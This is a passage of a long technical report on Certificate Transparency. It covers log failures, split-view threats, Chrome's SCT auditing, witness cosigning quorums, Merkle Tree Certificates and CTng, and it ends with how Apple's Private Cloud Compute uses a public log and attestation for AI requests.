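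This was a sensible compromise, but someone with the stolen key could still have backdated an SCT to before the cut-off. They would then have needed an SCT from only one other log instead of two. Under Chrome's rules at the time, that log would have had to be one of Google's.

### The log that forgot certificates

In March 2025, DigiCert's Nessie2025 log lost certificates after issuing SCTs for them. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) reports the company's findings. DigiCert had set up the log's database for 10,000 disk operations a second, but it needed at least 20,000. Around 19 March, submissions of finished certificates tripled, and the overloaded database began to drop entries. Automatic alerts reported slow responses from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear responsibility.

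The log's contents did not reveal the loss. The tree had never included the missing certificates, so its consistency proofs were valid and a monitor that rebuilt it would have computed the right root. Only someone who held an SCT for a missing certificate could notice, by requesting an inclusion proof that the log could not produce. DeBlasio's *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (2025) reports that Chrome's auditing system, which collects SCTs from users' browsers, had found several such cases.

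Two other DigiCert logs fell behind in the same weeks. On 17 March, Google had emailed DigiCert about missed deadlines, and the next day DigiCert's operations staff reported seeing no major problem. DeBlasio (2025) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* that Chrome retired both logs after its auditing kept finding certificates that the logs had not yet added.

A fourth log, Yeti2025, had reached 1.25 billion entries, although DigiCert had only tested its software with up to a billion. DigiCert warned that this log might fail too. Chrome hoped to keep it running until July, because closing it immediately would have left DigiCert with no log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year, and a replacement takes about 100 days to approve and distribute. By 9 July the log had "encountered unrecoverable errors", as Ibarra Lopez (2025) wrote in *Retiring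 Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

### Faults that look like attacks

Website owners generally did not have to act after these failures, because browsers keep accepting a certificate as long as one of its logs is still in good standing. Ayer wrote in 2021 that seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022 without affecting web users, and that certificates were much more likely to need early replacement because of a CA's mistakes than because of a log failure.

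Each of the three accidents could have been an attack. An operator who replaced one certificate with another after signing the checkpoint would have triggered the same alert as the flipped bit. An operator who wanted to hide a false certificate would have issued an SCT and never added the entry, as happened by accident with Nessie2025. O'Brien wrote that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior" and so treats nearly every incident as if it were intentional.

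This rule is hard on honest operators, who can lose a log because of one wrong bit, but it lets Chrome act without having to prove anyone's motives. A dishonest operator that dropped one chosen certificate and blamed an overloaded database might keep its reputation, but it would still lose the log.

But frequent faults make real attacks harder to notice. In the mailing-list thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, one participant objected to operators closing logs before browsers had retired them. All the certificates in that log had expired, so nobody could have missed one, but the closure would still set off alarms meant to warn that a monitor may be missing certificates. People would then learn to take those alarms less seriously.

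Ayer's list contains no malicious split view, although four logs signed contradictory checkpoints, which a split view also produces. Ayer explains at least three of these cases. In 2016, an operator reused a log's key for a test log. In 2017, another operator botched the recovery of a database. In 2020, an operator connected a test log to the system that coordinated its live logs. The causes of four failures of various kinds are unknown, but Ayer thinks the merge delay was probably to blame.

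This is reassuring about log operators' past conduct, but it is weak evidence that nobody has tried to show a false tree. If a log showed one to a few selected people, it could be detected only by comparing their checkpoints with everyone else's, which browsers don't do.

### A promise that browsers take on trust

Because browsers accept SCTs without checking inclusion, a CA that colluded with two logs from different operators could hide a certificate from every monitor.

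Browsers cannot remedy this by demanding an inclusion proof for every certificate, because a new certificate has no proof until the log adds it, which can take a day, and website owners expect it to work at once. Demanding proofs only for older certificates would not help, because the conspirators choose the dates on the certificate and the SCTs, so they could always make a false certificate look new.

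A browser could instead accept the certificate and check it the next day. Ayer (2018) points out in *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* that the browser would have to store every unchecked SCT until then, and that its storage is limited. An attacker could flood the browser with good certificates until it discarded the bad one. The browser would also have to tell the log which certificate it was asking about, and so which website its user had visited.

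Even a valid inclusion proof would not rule out a split view, because the proof could come from a second tree that the log's operator shows only to selected victims.

### Why browsers never gossiped

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected gossip, the exchange of checkpoints between users, to expose split views.

However, web browsers have no natural way to find and contact each other. The Internet Engineering Task Force worked on a document with several possible methods, but it became complicated and the group abandoned it. No major browser is known to have adopted gossip. Apple's iMessage uses it to check that users see the same list of encryption keys, which is easier because iMessage devices already exchange messages. Monitors can also compare checkpoints fairly easily because they are ordinary servers and there are few of them.

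Checkpoints can also reveal what a user has been reading. If a log signs a new checkpoint after each submission, asking about one checkpoint identifies a particular certificate. Ayer describes a proposal for logs to sign perhaps one checkpoint an hour and for browsers to use only those from the past 14 days. That would leave 336 checkpoints per log, few enough for every browser to check them all.

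The amount of data was another obstacle. Barnes (2017), in *WGLC comments on draft-ietf-trans-6962-bis-24*, estimated it for Mozilla from a month of submissions to one Google log. With a checkpoint for every 2,048 certificates, or about one every eight minutes, the log would sign about 6,000 checkpoints a month. Their hashes would take only 192 kilobytes, but a browser would also need a consistency proof of around 20 hashes to link each checkpoint to the next, adding up to about 4 megabytes a month for a single log. Barnes suggested building a separate small tree for each batch and chaining the roots together, which would have cut the monthly download to 192 kilobytes.

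The other way to address split views is to have witnesses sign a checkpoint before users rely on it. Users then don't have to find each other, but no browser requires witnesses for Certificate Transparency.

### Chrome's SCT auditing

Chrome has a partial substitute for checking inclusion. Since March 2021, it has sampled the SCTs its users encounter and checked whether Google has seen the matching entries.

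Finding a method that did not expose users' browsing took years. In 2015, Google proposed sending browsers' questions through the DNS, a plan it later dropped. Google reasoned that a user's DNS resolver already knows which sites the user visits. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey by Google researchers, explains why the plan would reveal more than that. The browser might send its question hours later through a different resolver. Browsers also look up addresses for links that the user never follows, so the extra question would confirm an actual visit.

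The survey also considers private information retrieval, a family of cryptographic methods for looking something up in a database without revealing what. One version took about a second of server time per query for a log of 268 million certificates, but it needs two identical copies of the log, run by parties who don't collude. A malicious log could also defeat it by answering each query with a different checkpoint, because the browser would reveal which certificate it was looking up when it checked whether that checkpoint was genuine.

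Chrome settled on something simpler, which depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns of dangerous websites:

- If Safe Browsing is off, Chrome audits nothing.
- With the default setting, Chrome picks a small proportion of connections and asks Google about an SCT from each, using a k-anonymous lookup. If Google should know the SCT but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the website's name.
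- With enhanced protection, Chrome uploads these details for a small proportion of connections without the lookup.

In a typical k-anonymous lookup, the browser hashes the item and sends only the first part of the hash. The server returns every hash in its database that starts the same way, and the browser checks whether its own is among them. If k entries share that beginning, the server can't determine which one the user looked up. A shorter beginning gives more privacy but makes the reply longer.

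Sampling is much more likely to detect large attacks than small ones. If Chrome checks a fraction p of connections, the chance that it checks at least one of n connections that use a false certificate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in 10,000. Chrome would be practically certain to detect an attack on the scale of DigiNotar's, with more than 650,000 connections. An attacker who used the certificate for only 100 connections to a few chosen people would have about a 1% chance of being detected. An attacker who controlled the victim's network might also be able to block the report.

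Auditing can catch accidents, as it did when it detected that Nessie2025 had lost certificates. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) explains that Chrome's security engineers take turns handling incidents reported by auditing or by Chrome's separate log monitor, and aim to respond within 24 hours.

### The rule that required a Google log

Until 2022, Chrome accepted a certificate only if at least one of its SCTs came from a log run by Google. There were few operators when the rule began, and Chrome could not check whether other companies ran their logs as promised. Ayer explained the rule in 2018 by saying that Google "obviously trusts its own logs".

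The rule made Google's logs a single point of failure for every CA. One user in the Let's Encrypt forum discussion *Security Research* recalled that a Google log outage in November 2018 had stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates.

Auditing allowed Chrome to drop the rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*). Google no longer needed to run one of the logs to find hidden certificates, because it could learn of them from its users' browsers.

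### Rescorla's critique

Eric Rescorla's objections to Certificate Transparency came up when Firefox adopted it, and he set them out in *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) on the blog Educated Guesswork. With public verification, a browser would accept a certificate only after checking that it is on the public record. Browsers check only that some logs have promised to put it there. Rescorla therefore regards an SCT as a countersignature showing that the log has seen the certificate. Barnes had said much the same for the Firefox team in 2017.

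Rescorla argues that if browsers get only countersigning, the Merkle trees are mostly unnecessary, because logs could countersign certificates and publish them in a plain list. The trees make a log fragile, because it has to meet tight deadlines with a structure it can never correct. Rescorla cites a flipped bit that ended another DigiCert log in 2023 and a Cloudflare outage that November that made thousands of certificates miss their deadline. The essay still calls Certificate Transparency exceedingly useful, since most CA errors are honest mistakes and a dishonest CA now needs accomplices.

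Emily Stark of Chrome pointed out that Rescorla had overlooked SCT auditing. Ryan Hurst, who had worked on security at Google, argued that Chrome's rules for logs had more to do with keeping the whole system healthy than with needing to trust the logs, and that auditing had let Chrome relax those rules. On 25 December 2023, Rescorla revised the essay, replacing the claim that Certificate Transparency had "more or less given up on public verifiability" with the claim that it provides a fairly limited form of it.

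Rescorla's main point was still that auditing finds a hidden certificate only after someone has accepted it, and that it works because Google holds a copy of every log and reports honestly on what is missing. Users of other browsers benefit only indirectly, when Google acts on what it finds.

Ayer had been more relaxed about log failures two years earlier, in the post about Yeti 2022. Ayer thought that browsers had planned for failures by requiring several SCTs, and that the web's inability to replace large numbers of certificates quickly was a bigger problem. Rescorla links to the post and admits to being less optimistic.

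Rescorla is right about what a browser has verified when it accepts a certificate. The case against the trees is weaker, because monitors use them even if browsers don't. With a plain list, an operator could quietly remove an old entry, and a monitor that had kept a copy might be unable to prove it. A signed checkpoint provides that proof without Google's help. Ayer's count also suggests that most failures came from delayed merging and unsuitable databases, which engineers could fix without giving up the trees.

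### Static logs

In 2023, Filippo Valsorda proposed a log design now called the static CT API. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt adopted it. Running Let's Encrypt's older logs in the cloud cost nearly seven figures a year. Each log kept 7 to 10 terabytes in a relational database, and a test log had failed when it reached the database's 16-terabyte limit. Monitors that tried to download everything overloaded the logs, so operators limited download speeds, which delayed the discovery of false certificates.

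A static log stores its tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each holding up to 256 hashes or certificates. A full tile never changes, so any web server or cloud storage service can host it. Monitors download the tiles and work out the proofs themselves, so the log no longer has to compute an answer to each request.

The log also collects submissions for a short time and adds them to the tree before it signs and returns the SCTs, which removes the merge delay. If the storage is overloaded, the CA has to wait for its SCT or try another log, whereas at Nessie2025 the CA got an SCT for a certificate that disappeared.

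The specification requires a log to fix an entry's position before it signs the SCT, but lets it publish the entry later. Chrome therefore allows a delay of up to one minute, as DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. Ayer advises operators to sign nothing until the new checkpoint is safely stored. Sunlight, a program for running static logs, has a safeguard that detects a reused key or two programs writing to the same log, and Ayer wants all log software to copy it. Ayer estimates that these measures and tiled storage would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

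Chrome began accepting SCTs from static logs in March 2025, but only alongside one from an older log, in case the new software failed. By November, it had approved static logs from three operators. In *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025), Chrome proposed dropping the condition and said certificates could safely do without an older log from mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting certificates in its older logs at the end of November 2025. In January, it confirmed in *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt CT Log Changes* that those logs would shut down after February 2026. Cloudflare has also launched static logs (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*).

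Lower costs may also be attracting new operators. Rescorla counted six in Chrome's programme in 2023, and Acer listed eight in October 2025. One of the two newcomers, IPng Networks, runs static logs. It retired one in September 2025, about two weeks after starting it, because a software bug had put incorrect data into two entries. Logs of the older design have also continued to fail. In April 2026, Sectigo found a corrupted database index in one of its logs and rebuilt it. Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, then reported that the new index was showing signs of corruption too.

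An SCT from a static log includes the certificate's position in the tree, so a browser could fetch the right tiles and check for itself that the certificate is in the log. Aas calls this a step towards direct verification. The browser would still need a way to hide which tiles it requests, and a checkpoint it could confirm everyone else had seen.

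## Witness cosigning and the networks that provide it

In witness cosigning, outside parties called witnesses verify each checkpoint before anyone relies on it and add signatures, called cosignatures. The user's software counts these and rejects a checkpoint that has too few. Users therefore don't have to compare checkpoints with each other, which gossip requires.

### A test with thousands of witnesses

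Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed witness cosigning for any organisation whose signature many computers trust, such as a CA, a time server or a company that publishes software updates. They assumed an attacker who may hold the organisation's private key and the keys of several witnesses, and who may also control the victim's internet connection and so block gossip and log lookups. Cosignatures arrive with the signed statement, so the victim's software can check them without contacting anybody.

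If an attacker controls at most f witnesses, a user who requires f + 1 cosignatures knows that at least one honest witness has seen the statement. That witness may not detect a false certificate, but it can publish what it signed, and someone else may then notice that the certificate is false. Syta and colleagues argue that this makes a stolen key much less useful to an attacker who needs secrecy.

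Thousands of separate signatures would be slow to collect and check, so the researchers built a system, CoSi, that merges them into one. Each witness has a secret number xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. G is a fixed public value, chosen so that nobody knows a practical way to work back from Xᵢ to xᵢ. To sign a statement S:

1. Each witness picks a random secret vᵢ and sends G^vᵢ to a coordinator, who multiplies these values together to get V.
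2. The coordinator computes c = hash(V, S) and sends it to the witnesses.
3. Each witness answers with rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the coordinator adds the answers to get r.

The collective signature is the pair (c, r). A verifier multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X and computes G^r · X^c. The secret keys cancel out and leave V, so the verifier can check that hash(V, S) equals c. If all the witnesses take part, however many there are, the signature is less than 100 bytes. If some are offline, the signature records which ones, and the verifier leaves their keys out of the product.

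The team tested CoSi on 32 machines, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for each round trip between witnesses. Signing took slightly over two seconds on average with 8,192 witnesses, and the largest test had 33,825. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The results show that a very large group can sign quickly enough, but the team ran every witness itself, so it did not test whether thousands of independent organisations would take part.

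The researchers also added cosigning to Google's CT log software, which took one person less than a week. This would not have directly benefited browsers, because the cosignatures were on checkpoints and browsers check only SCTs.

### From a new checkpoint to a cosignature

The witness networks of 2026 are far smaller and use separate signatures. Under their common specification, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness has to store only the latest checkpoint it cosigned for each log.

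After adding entries, the log sends the witness three things: the size of the checkpoint that the witness last cosigned, the new checkpoint, and a consistency proof between the two. In the specification's example, the log has grown from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163. The witness then works through these steps:

1. It looks up the log and checks the log's signature on the new checkpoint. It refuses logs and keys it doesn't know.
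2. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has, so that the log can prepare the right proof.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
5. It returns a cosignature that includes the time.

The log repeats this with its other witnesses and attaches their cosignatures to the checkpoint. A user who receives an entry, an inclusion proof and the cosigned checkpoint can verify everything offline, without revealing to any log or witness operator which entry they looked at.

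If the proof fails, the witness must not sign, but it may keep the request. A checkpoint that carries the log's signature and doesn't extend an earlier one can be evidence against the log.

The witness has to carry out steps 2 to 4 without interruption. Suppose its record stands at 90 entries and two requests arrive together, one for 100 entries and one for 120. If the witness checks both against 90, saves 120 and then saves 100, its record omits 20 entries that it cosigned. The log could then replace those 20 and get the witness to cosign the altered tree too, as it could with a dishonest witness.

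A single cosignature shows only that the witness has seen no split view from the log, not that none exists, according to a 2022 message on the mailing list of the software-signing project Sigsum. A witness's first cosignature for a log shows even less, because the witness has nothing to compare the checkpoint with. A log that showed one tree to one witness and a different tree to another could get honest cosignatures from both for years. To rule this out, a user needs cosignatures from enough independent witnesses.

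### How many cosignatures are enough

Let n be the number of witnesses, f the number of dishonest ones and k the quorum, the number of cosignatures a user demands. For a split view, the log needs k cosignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2k in total. An honest witness signs at most one of the two, because the other would fail its consistency check, while a dishonest witness can sign both. The most the log can collect is therefore (n − f) + 2f = n + f. A split view is impossible if

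2k > n + f.

If 2k is not greater than n + f, the log can divide the honest witnesses into two groups, show each group a different tree, and have the dishonest witnesses sign both.

A larger quorum makes the log easier to stop. Users accept a new checkpoint only if at least k of the n witnesses cosign it, so the log can't publish checkpoints they will accept when more than n − k witnesses are unavailable.

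| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Absent witnesses it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 of 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 of 15 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 of 15 | 8 | 3 |

One dishonest witness can defeat a two-of-three threshold, even though that threshold is a natural choice. Suppose witnesses A and B are honest and C is not. The log shows one tree to A and another to B, and C signs both. Each checkpoint now has two cosignatures, so users accept whichever one they are shown. Here 2k and n + f both equal 4, so the formula's condition is not met.

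If a log needs cosignatures from ten of fifteen witnesses, four dishonest witnesses are too few to get two conflicting trees cosigned, because 2k is 20 and n + f is only 19. With a fifth, the log could show one tree to five of the honest witnesses and another to the remaining five, and the dishonest witnesses could cosign both, giving each tree the ten cosignatures it needs. The log keeps running if five witnesses go offline, but stops if a sixth does.

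Dishonest witnesses may also refuse to sign, so n − f must be at least k for the log to keep running without them. Together with the first condition, this requires n to be greater than 3f. Syta and colleagues give the same rule in a footnote, with at least 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 cosignatures. Tolerating four dishonest witnesses therefore requires a group of at least 13 and a quorum of nine.

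The f + 1 cosignatures in the basic model give weaker protection. In the example with A, B and C, each of the two trees has been seen by an honest witness, so neither is completely secret, but somebody still has to compare what A and B signed.

Monitors also need protection from a log that withholds new checkpoints. Notes by Sigsum (2021) describe an attack in which the log keeps giving a monitor an old checkpoint while collecting cosignatures for newer ones. The log then adds a false entry, and a user accepts it because the newest checkpoint has a full quorum. The monitor learns of the entry late or never. No witness has broken a rule and the log has never contradicted itself, so there is no misbehaviour to prove afterwards.

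Each cosignature includes a time, so a monitor can reject a checkpoint whose cosignatures are old. But a witness that hasn't received the newer checkpoint would still put a fresh time on the old one. If monitors require m cosignatures, the argument about split views applies again, and k + m must be greater than n + f. At least one honest witness will then have signed both checkpoints, and it won't sign the old one again after signing the new one. With 15 witnesses, four of them dishonest, and users who require only eight cosignatures, monitors would have to require 12. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* says that monitors may need more cosignatures than users do, but doesn't specify how they should get them.

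### Who runs witnesses in 2026

The first large network used OmniWitness, a program by TrustFabric, the Google team that also maintains Google's CT logs. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the network covered several logs unrelated to website certificates, including Sigsum's logs, logs for Android software and Linux firmware, and the Go checksum database, a public record of the hashes of software packages written in the Go programming language. Volunteers helped run the witnesses, but keeping everyone's software and list of logs up to date proved hard.

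TrustFabric's ArmoredWitness is a small device with open hardware that a custodian plugs in and leaves running. In an undated article, transparency.dev counts 15 of these devices, placed with trusted custodians around the world, but only one "reputational unit" behind the network, TrustFabric itself.

In the quorum formula, f counts separate failures, but one team provides the software for all 15 devices. A bad update or a court order to that team could affect every device at once, raising f from 0 to 15. Against such a failure, a quorum of ten of these devices protects users about as well as a single witness. The custodians still help because a power cut or a threat to one of them affects only one device. The team also lists every firmware release in a public log, so a malicious update would probably leave evidence.

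Sigsum has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Its logs record signed checksums of software so that developers can find out if someone else has used their signing keys. Users' tools come with a policy that lists which logs and witnesses to trust. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, describes the first policy meant for production, which has two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis each run a witness, and the first two also run the logs. Rudberg points out that all three share a parent company. The file-encryption program age already uses this policy for its releases.

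One of Sigsum's test policies requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses. Rudberg writes in an example that this should give reasonable reliability, though one dishonest witness could defeat the policy.

Several newer witnesses take their lists of logs from witness-network.org. A log operator applies there once, and the witnesses load the updated list automatically. Most of these witnesses are not yet live services. Two are for testing and development, and three are staging witnesses, which resemble a live service but receive new software first.

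| Operator | Witnesses running | Production witness |
|---|---|---|
| Google (TrustFabric) | 1 development, 1 staging | In preparation |
| IPng Networks | 1 testing, 1 staging | Under construction, with no launch date |
| Geomys | 1 staging | None listed |
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | 3 production | Running, with one parent company |
| TrustFabric's custodians | 15 ArmoredWitness devices | Running, with one organisation behind them |

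Witnesses seem to have enough capacity. IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. Reliability is less certain. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs", and nobody gets a call at night if it fails. The witness also runs inside the same program as Geomys' own test logs, so it would add little as a check on those.

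If organisations under common ownership count as one, the table contains only four independent organisations: Google, IPng Networks, Geomys and the parent company of the Sigsum operators. They could support a three-of-four quorum, which withstands one dishonest or one absent member. Three of the four describe their witnesses as unfinished or run on a best-effort basis. Google and IPng Networks also run versions of the same witness software, OmniWitness, so one bug could affect both.

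### Unread entries, missing entries and coercion

A witness checks that a log has only grown, but never reads its entries. It would have cosigned the logs containing Symantec's google.com precertificate and Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, because those logs had only grown. It would also have cosigned the Yeti 2022 log after a bit flip that consistency proofs could not reveal.

Syta and colleagues wanted witnesses to check more than this when they could do so quickly. For example, a witness for software updates might rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the published version. Today's networks leave such checks to monitors, so a witness is cheap to run and can serve almost any kind of log. However, a log with many witnesses and no monitors could be full of false entries.

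A witness also cannot detect something that never reached the log. Cosigning would not have recovered the certificates that Nessie2025 lost, and Kazakhstan's false certificates were never in a log. Unless their software accepts unlogged statements, cosigning can help with lost entries if users demand an inclusion proof against a cosigned checkpoint, because they then reject anything missing from the tree.

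Governments can also coerce witnesses. A court or security service might order a witness to sign a false checkpoint, hand over its private key or stop signing. Witnesses that answer to the same government should therefore be grouped together in the formula. If five of 15 witnesses are in one country, and its government also controls the log, a quorum of ten no longer prevents a split view. If six are in that country, the government could also halt the log by ordering them to stop signing.

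Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into regions, each with its own quorum, and requiring a certain number of regions to agree. The arithmetic is the same as for individual witnesses. If one government controls a whole region, requiring two of three regions to agree is not enough, but requiring three of four is, provided the quorum inside each of the other regions is sound.

They also consider witnesses who refuse to sign, perhaps to extort money. A phone maker could demand many cosignatures for automatic updates but let the owner install an update by hand with few or none, so refusing would achieve little. However, an attacker who can talk the owner into a manual update would then no longer need the witnesses.

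Somebody has to choose the witnesses, because if anyone could join, an attacker could create enough fake witnesses to fill a quorum (a Sybil attack). Sigsum's developers choose the witnesses for the policies built into their tools, and browser makers would presumably choose them for the web. Users who worry about browser makers' power over CAs would have the same reason to worry about their power over witnesses.

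### Merkle Tree Certificates

Chrome plans to bring cosigning to website certificates in 2027, mainly to keep certificates small. A powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures that certificates use today, and the replacements are much larger. A modern signature can be as short as 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, takes 2,420 bytes. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate that the CA's signature and two SCTs would together take 7,260 bytes at that size. They propose a format that needs fewer signatures because it combines issuing a certificate with logging it.

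In the new format, each CA keeps its own log instead of sending precertificates to other organisations' logs, and a certificate comes from an entry in that log:

1. The CA checks the applicant and adds an entry with the website's name and a hash of its public key.
2. The CA signs a checkpoint, and also the root of a subtree, a part of the tree that contains the newest entries.
3. Cosigners check that the log has only grown and add their signatures. Some of them are mirrors, which also keep a copy of the entries for others to read.
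4. The CA puts together the certificate from the website's details, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures.

The browser checks the inclusion proof itself, so it no longer has to trust an SCT, which is only a promise to add the certificate to the log later.

A second version of the certificate needs no signatures. The CA periodically marks the current size of its log as a landmark, and browsers download the matching subtree roots in the background. A website can then send just an inclusion proof, which is 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, for a subtree of about four million entries. The website still needs the longer version for browsers that haven't downloaded the latest landmarks, and for a new certificate that no landmark covers yet.

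*Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026) sets out Chrome's provisional rules. The longer version of a certificate will need one cosignature from the CA and one from a mirror run by a different organisation. Chrome requires a mirror rather than a plain witness so that the entries stay readable if the CA's own server fails. For the shorter version, Google's servers will check that others have mirrored the log before they send out a landmark. The browser receives no cosignatures with the shorter version, so it relies on Google's check.

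*Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (Google, 2026) states that it will be "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree". The certificate does have to be in a tree, but a CA and one dishonest mirror could sign a tree that they show only to their victims. Today, hiding a certificate from monitors takes a CA and two log operators, one of which may be the CA itself. DeBlasio more accurately claims that the new rule offers a similar level of transparency to the current one.

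One outside cosignature is also not enough to prevent a split view. With two honest mirrors, a CA could give each a different tree, and browsers would accept certificates from both trees. Monitors could discover this only afterwards, by comparing the mirrors' copies. Requiring more cosignatures would make the certificate larger again, since ten ML-DSA-44 cosignatures take about 24 kilobytes.

Few organisations have a reason to run logs for other people's certificates, so Chrome will at first expect every CA to run a mirror that all the others can use. Chrome will monitor mirrors and CAs' logs during testing (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). Both should be available 99% of the time over any 30 days, and most of a mirror's checkpoints should be no more than a few minutes behind the CA's.

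Logs need to keep entries available for only 14 days after a certificate expires. This keeps logs small, but it could hamper investigations. The jabber.ru investigators did not find the first false certificate, issued in April 2023, until October. Under the 14-day minimum, a log could have deleted a 90-day certificate from that April by early August, and the investigators would have needed a monitor's copy.

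Google's timetable has three phases:

| Phase | Planned date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under way in February 2026 | Chrome and Cloudflare test the format on real connections, with an ordinary certificate behind each one |
| 2 | First quarter of 2027 | Organisations that had a CT log usable in Chrome before 1 February 2026 can help to issue the first public certificates |
| 3 | Third quarter of 2027 | Chrome opens its new root programme to other CAs |

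Chrome also planned to accept applications from July 2026 for a separate test programme, whose keys will not carry over into production. DeBlasio stresses that none of the details are final. The format was still an Internet Engineering Task Force draft in May 2026, when Benjamin (2026) issued a revised version of *Merkle Tree Certificates*.

Google also wants prospective CAs to first show that they can run a mirror reliably, and it hopes that continuous outside monitoring can replace annual audits. Symantec's case partly supports that hope, since its partners' auditors missed faults that a search of the logs exposed. But a log could not have shown how poorly those partners checked applicants, so Google is also exploring public records of how a CA checked that an applicant controlled a domain.

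### CTng

*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference, describes a rival design in which monitors do the cosigning. Monitors have the entries as well as the checkpoints. In each period, every log sends its new certificates and a signed tree head to all the monitors. Each monitor forwards the tree head to the others and waits long enough for any conflicting one to reach it. It also checks that the certificates it received produce the root in the tree head. If they do and no conflicting tree head has arrived, the monitor signs. The tree head becomes valid once f + 1 monitors have signed it.

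If a log signs two conflicting tree heads for the same period, the pair proves misbehaviour. If a log sends nothing, f + 1 monitors can jointly declare it faulty. Browsers download the approved tree heads once per period and use them to check the inclusion proof in each certificate, so they don't have to ask anyone about a particular website.

With f dishonest members, CTng needs only 2f + 1 monitors, whereas cosigning needs 3f + 1 witnesses for the log to keep running without the dishonest ones. If f is four, CTng needs nine monitors and five signatures, while cosigning needs 13 witnesses and nine cosignatures. CTng needs fewer because its monitors communicate before they sign, so honest monitors will have seen both checkpoints if two conflict. Honest witnesses may sign conflicting checkpoints because each has seen only one.

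This works only if messages between honest monitors arrive within a known time. An attacker who could delay them longer might get two honest monitors to approve different tree heads. The quorum rule for witnesses has no such requirement, because the witnesses never have to contact one another.

Kong and colleagues tested a prototype with 32 monitors and 400,000 new certificates an hour, about the worldwide rate in late 2024. When the system was set to tolerate three dishonest monitors, the last honest one finished after about 33 seconds. When it was set to tolerate eight, this took 67 seconds, or 35 if the logs split the data into coded pieces. These are good results, but they come from virtual machines on a test network with made-up certificates, and the researchers say trials across distant locations still need to be done.

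The design also covers revocation, which witness cosigning does not address. Each CA keeps a list with one bit per certificate, and the monitors approve changes to it the same way they approve tree heads. A CA therefore can't tell some users that a certificate is revoked and others that it is still valid. With a hundred million certificates and daily updates, a browser would download about 249 kilobytes a day.

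This would make website owners wait to use new certificates. A browser can't accept a new certificate until it has downloaded the approved tree head for that period, which in the worst case takes slightly more than two periods. With daily updates, a new site could wait over two days for its certificate to work everywhere. Ten-minute periods would shorten the wait to a little over 20 minutes, but browsers would then have to fetch updates 144 times a day.

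## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a public log for an AI service

A transparency log can list software as well as certificates. Apple keeps one for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. A large model can't practically work on an encrypted prompt, so the server has to decrypt it, and users of most AI services have to trust what the company says about what happens next. With PCC, which Apple announced in June 2024, the device checks what software a server is running before sending it anything.

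People use PCC without being told. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested Apple's AI features on a Mac. Proofreading ran on the Mac, but a request to summarise an email went to PCC. They found no setting that would keep every request on the device.

### One request from phone to server

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes roughly these steps:

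1. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company runs, so Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address. It includes a token showing that it may use the service, which Apple can't trace to the user.
2. A load balancer suggests a few servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking.
3. The phone obtains an attestation for each server, a statement signed by the server's chip. It contains hashes of the server's software and comes with a public key for encrypting data to that server.
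4. The phone checks that Apple has certified the chip and that the hashes match a release in the public log. It rejects any server that fails.
5. The phone encrypts the email and the instructions so that only the remaining servers can read them.
6. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

This is stricter than a browser's check of an SCT, because the phone requires the software to be in the log already. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a server can handle requests while outsiders have only a hash to examine.

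### Attestation from the chip's key upward

Attestation begins with a private key that never leaves the hardware. In Apple's own servers, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave protects this key. An attesting chip has a narrower function than DigiNotar's hardware module, which signed whatever the intruder asked it to. The hardware measures the software by hashing it, and the chip signs the measurements. Apple's servers also run only code that Apple has signed.

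The attestation has to be tied to the server's encryption key. Otherwise, as AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* explains, a server could present a genuine attestation and then have the phone encrypt its data with someone else's key.

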